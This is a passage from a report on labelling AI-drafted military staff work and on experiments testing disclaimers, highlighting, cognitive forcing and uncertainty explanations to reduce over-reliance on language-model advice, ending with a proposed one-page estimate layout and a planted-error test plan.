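The incentives inside the Pentagon may be different, since its leaders are pressing everyone to use AI. The corporal who wrote procedures with GenAI.mil reported getting "a lot of kudos", and the headline of the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* goes on to describe the platform as the one "that wrote this article". But a commander who likes AI in general might still think less of a captain whose estimate came from it, and a captain who isn't sure how the commander will react will probably leave off the AI label.

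### Rules on labelling

Many American military rules on machine-written text concern checking. The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) calls for a "robust review process" because models make things up. Such a review should reduce errors, but a reader of the finished paper cannot see whether it took place.

Other rules preserve a record of AI use. Under a memo from the U.S. Army (2025), prompts and AI-generated content can count as official records, and personnel must disclose them in response to public requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The people who run Army AI systems must identify and keep this material, according to Executive Gov. An investigator could therefore trace the fuel figure back to the captain's prompt weeks later, but the commander sees only the slide during the briefing.

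Rules that require visible labels for AI use tend to cover material for the public. A Defense Department instruction on public affairs, as Executive Gov summarises it, says that images and other visuals made or edited with generative AI should cite its use. Communications staff in the U.S. Marine Corps must note AI adjustments in the caption and the file's metadata, even for basic colour correction. Neither rule covers an AI-generated estimate of how much fuel a brigade has.

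Intelligence analysis is an exception, because officers there have had instructions on citing AI since December 2024. In military education, Air University's *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing* describes a statement used at the Naval Postgraduate School, in which authors name the tool and explain why and how they used it. A fourth part on what the author had checked would be more useful to a commander than the other three.

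The Department of the Interior (2026), a civilian agency, has a broader standard, under which official content "generated or significantly influenced" by generative AI should cite it. If the Army adopted the same wording, the captain's estimate would clearly need a citation. It is much less clear whether the section chief's summary would need one, or a slide that keeps only "3 DAYS" from the model's text.

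## Designs tested against over-trust

A commander who knows that a model wrote a paragraph still has to decide whether the paragraph is right. Researchers have tried to help people decide by changing how a model's advice looks, when it appears and what comes with it. These changes often make people accept fewer wrong answers, but several also make them accept fewer right ones.

### Three changes to the same advice

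*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three designs in an experiment with 400 Americans. Each person answered two hard LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two glass jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The researchers controlled whether the advice was good or bad, and gave right and wrong LSAT answers equally often.

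One group saw the model's answer and its reasons. The other three saw altered versions:

- **Disclaimer:** the same text, plus a reminder to verify it because the model might not know the reader's whole situation.
- **Highlighting:** the same text, with pink or red on words the model was unsure of. Red marked words to which it had given a probability below about 37%.
- **Hidden answer:** an argument that never stated its answer. For the jars, the text gave every step of the calculation except the last.

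The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, "accepted" means the person moved more than halfway to the model's figure, and "right" means the figure would have improved the person's estimate.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT: plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| LSAT: disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
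| LSAT: highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| LSAT: hidden answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Jars: plain advice | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Jars: disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 21 |
| Jars: highlighting | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Jars: hidden answer | 45% | 45% | 0 |

Bo and colleagues conclude that the designs reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve people's choice of when to rely on the model. They measured that choice by dividing the first column by the second. Only the disclaimer raised this ratio significantly, and only on the LSAT (p = 0.04), which could easily be luck given 12 such tests from two questions. The other designs may also have helped a little on the LSAT. By a rough calculation, each change in the gap has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

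Hiding the answer worked worst on the jar task. It lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 16 points and of right advice by 35, so people accepted good and bad advice equally often. (The paper gives p = 0.17 for the 35-point drop, which seems far too high for a change that size.) It also nearly doubled the ratio of time spent on the advice to time spent on the original question. Many people apparently chose not to do the final calculation themselves. All three designs made the advice seem less helpful.

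### Why accepting fewer errors need not mean better judgment

Suppose an officer sorts a model's answers by how convincing they seem. Of 100 right answers, 50 seem strong, 30 fair and 20 weak. Of 100 wrong answers, 40 seem strong, 30 fair and 30 weak. If the officer accepts every answer that seems strong or fair, they will accept 80 right answers and 70 wrong ones.

After a stern warning, the officer accepts only the answers that look strong, 50 of them right and 40 wrong. The officer now accepts far fewer wrong answers, but the gap between right and wrong answers accepted is still ten points. The warning raised the officer's standard for accepting an answer without changing how convincing any answer seemed. To help the officer tell right answers from wrong ones, a design has to make wrong answers look weaker or right ones look stronger, for example by showing that a fuel total leaves out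 a battalion.

As with hedges, this loses more right answers when the model is more accurate. If the model is right 90% of the time, the stricter officer loses nine right answers for every wrong one avoided. Based on the LSAT figures, an officer using highlighting would lose seven.

### Committing to an answer first

An officer who has already worked out a figure has something to compare with the model's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested deciding first in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept advice. Their analysis covered 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion,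 or wait 30 seconds for it.

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it at once followed it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. Under the forcing designs, people followed it 48% of the time and chose the right ingredient 27% of the time. People with no AI chose the right ingredient for the same meals 49% of the time, so the forcing designs removed only part of the harm.

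Overall accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), so people must have made fewer correct choices with forcing when the AI was right. By a rough calculation, their accuracy on those meals fell from 72% to 67%. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same changes would mean about 4.5 fewer correct choices per 100 meals when it was right and about 1.9 more when it was wrong. People also found the forcing designs more complex. The published figures pool all three designs, so they don't show how much committing first contributed.

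Later results are discouraging. In an experiment by Bo and colleagues, all participants committed to an answer to each LSAT question before seeing the advice. The group given plain advice still switched to the wrong answer in 56% of the cases where it had initially disagreed with wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed most clearly among people who do not much enjoy hard thinking.

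Trainee doctors interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* typically described forming their own view and then checking it with a language model, although no software required them to. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." This habit is sensible, but interviews can't show that it works.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to staff work, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried through into the draft. Before their final verdict, some people had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step failed or changed, some did both,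 and some did neither.

People prompted to look for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those prompted to consider what might go wrong missed the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from people given no prompt. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group with no prompt. This evidence gives little reason to recommend either prompt, although people thought the one about what might go wrong was more helpful.

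### Explanations that follow the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) changed the explanation according to how much the reader trusted the AI. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, made a final choice and learned whether each answer was correct. They then rated their trust in the AI out of ten.

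Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The adaptive design gave reasons for the AI's answer when trust was below five, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above eight. In a test on the science questions with a real but small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, acceptance of wrong advice at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and acceptance of right advice at low trust rose from 34.9% to 55.6%. But each group had only 30 people, and the design may have changed whose trust became high or low, so the high-trust moments in the two groups may not be strictly comparable.

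Reasons for doubt helped less when people saw them every time. A ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced mistakes on the science questions, and would be easy to adopt if it works elsewhere.

The main drawback is that the system needs a measure of how much the user trusts it. These participants reported their trust after every problem, just after seeing the right answer, but a staff may wait days to learn whether an estimate was right. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of each session, their best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported. Two officers could also come to a meeting after one had read an argument for an estimate and the other an argument against it.

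### Explaining why the model is unsure

The method in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) gives reasons for a model's doubt, whereas a hedge such as "I'm not sure" gives the reader nothing to check. The method finds passages in the evidence that agree or conflict, and has the model describe how they affected its certainty.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested explanations of an AI's uncertainty on 208 people. For each of eight factual claims, people chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong. With explanations of uncertainty, people accepted 71.4% of right verdicts and 32.1% of wrong ones. The figures were 76.1% and 39.5% with ordinary explanations, and 72.8% and 35.5% with only the verdict and a percentage for its certainty. None of the differences between the three designs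 was statistically significant. Some people found the explanations of uncertainty confusing, and the method needs access to a model's internal probabilities, which limits the choice of model.

All 208 participants could open two source documents in the same window as the verdict. Of these, 64% opened both for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened a link in about a quarter of cases. People seem more likely to read sources when they are on the same page, although the tasks differed in other ways too. Written explanations reduced this reading. Without one, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those given either kind.

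### Choosing which analysis to show

In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had people predict whether someone earned over $50,000 or whether a defendant would reoffend. A simple statistical model gave a prediction, and GPT-4 wrote a short comment on each fact in the person's profile. Showing all the comments made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance, whether people saw them together or one at a time.

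The researchers then built a system that chose the comments. It first estimated the best answer by combining the statistical model's prediction with what a person would probably have decided alone. It then used records of earlier participants to pick the comments most likely to move the reader towards that answer. In a second experiment with 844 people, the system significantly reduced acceptance of wrong predictions on both tasks and did not significantly change acceptance of right ones. It was also quicker, showing two or three comments per case instead of nearly five.

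This is the best result of the group, but the readers had not become better judges. The system made the judgment and chose evidence to persuade them to accept it. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to manipulate decisions. The method also needs many past cases with known answers, and no headquarters has records of hundreds of comparable enemy attacks.

### A one-page layout for an estimate

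A simpler option is to put the same few items on every page the model drafts. The example below uses invented figures for the brigade mentioned earlier, whose fuel report left out 2nd Battalion.

| Part of the page | Sample entry | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Fuel will last three days at 40 km a day. | Limited: hiding the answer did harm on the jars |
| Checkable inputs | Reported: 180,000 litres. Assumed for 2nd Battalion: 60,000. Use: 2,000 litres per km. 240,000 ÷ 2,000 = 120 km, or three days. | Supported by experiments on mazes and logic questions |
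| Source passage | The totals from the fuel report of 11 May, copied onto the page | Supported by experiments on factual questions |
| Strongest contrary argument | The fuel may be unevenly spread, so one battalion could stop on the first day. | Mixed |
| What would change the answer | At 60 km a day, two days. If 2nd Battalion has under 20,000 litres, less than two and a half days. | A guess |
| Authorship mark | Gemini drafted this on 12 May. The logistics captain checked the sums but has not phoned 2nd Battalion. | A guess |

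The inputs and the source passage have the best support, though none of the evidence comes from officers. The contrary argument is risky, because showing arguments for and against has made people less likely to accept right answers as well as wrong ones. It should name something a reader can check, as this one does. The closest experiment, on the what-if prompt, does not support listing what would change the answer, though the list seems sensible because plans change. Nobody has shown that an authorship mark helps readers catch errors, but this one does record what the captain has not done.

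The page has no paragraph of persuasive reasons because explanations seem to draw readers away from the evidence. Before opening the page, the officer would commit to a rough figure by writing it down.

Military practice already includes some of these measures. The Army's format for a running estimate separates facts from assumptions, intelligence analysts must describe their sources, and GenAI.mil reminds users to double-check its output. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, partly funded Srinivasan and Thomason's work under a programme on "friction" in conversations with AI.

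### Testing the layout with planted errors

A headquarters could test the page during an exercise. Someone outside the test would collect old estimates with known answers, prepare each in both the usual format and the new layout, and plant one error in half of them. The errors Ghosh and colleagues used were wrong, missing and irrelevant steps. A staff should add outdated sources and false assumptions.

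The same error has to appear in both formats and run through the whole page, as a model's own mistake would. If the model has used the wrong fuel consumption rate, the totals should be calculated from that rate. Otherwise the layout will help readers catch errors that are more obvious than any a real model would make.

Suppose 30 officers each read 12 estimates, six in each format, and half of each six contain an error. For each one, the officer chooses to use it, reject it or ask for a specific check. Asking for the right check counts as catching the error. The result might look like this:

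| | Sound estimates accepted, of 90 | Flawed estimates accepted, of 90 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual format | 81 (90%) | 63 (70%) | 20 points |
| New layout | 72 (80%) | 45 (50%) | 30 |

The layout would have lowered acceptance of flawed estimates by 20 points, with a margin of error of about 14. But the gap between acceptance of sound and flawed estimates would have widened by only ten points, with a margin of about 17, so the officers might have become stricter with all estimates. With four times as many officers, the second margin would shrink to about nine points, just small enough for a ten-point change to show that they had become better at telling sound estimates from flawed ones. Several headquarters would probably have to pool their results to reach that number of officers. These margins treat every judgment as independent.

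The tester should also record how long each page takes. It would also help to start with a run of sound estimates, as in the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, because real staffs grow used to a model that is usually right. After the test, somebody has to remove every planted error before the estimates go back into the files.

### Skipped steps and unread warnings

Tired officers will probably skip any step that takes effort. In the jar task, people who had to finish a calculation ignored much of the good advice, and an officer who has to type a first estimate before seeing the model's can type any number. Warren and colleagues set a limit of five minutes per claim and most people still read the evidence, but officers would have less time than that for each claim in the last hour before a briefing.

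Time pressure is less of a problem for the layout because the model fills in most of it and the officer only has to read it. An officer with 20 seconds can still see that 2nd Battalion's fuel level is an assumption, as long as this appears near the top. Having officers commit to their own answer before they see the model's takes more time and should probably be kept for decisions that could lose a battalion.

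The disclaimer worked well on LSAT questions, but each person saw it only four times in about ten minutes. An officer might see the reminder in GenAI.mil 40 times a day. Bo and colleagues doubt that the disclaimer would keep working with repeated use, because people learn to ignore alarms that are usually unfounded.

A warning is more useful when it appears less often. Suppose 100 pages each contain one estimate, and ten of the estimates are wrong. A warning on every page is right 10% of the time and does not show which pages contain errors. If a system warns about only 20 pages and seven of them contain errors, 35% of its warnings are right, and an officer has reason to read them. The other three errors are then on pages without warnings, which officers may check less carefully than they did before.
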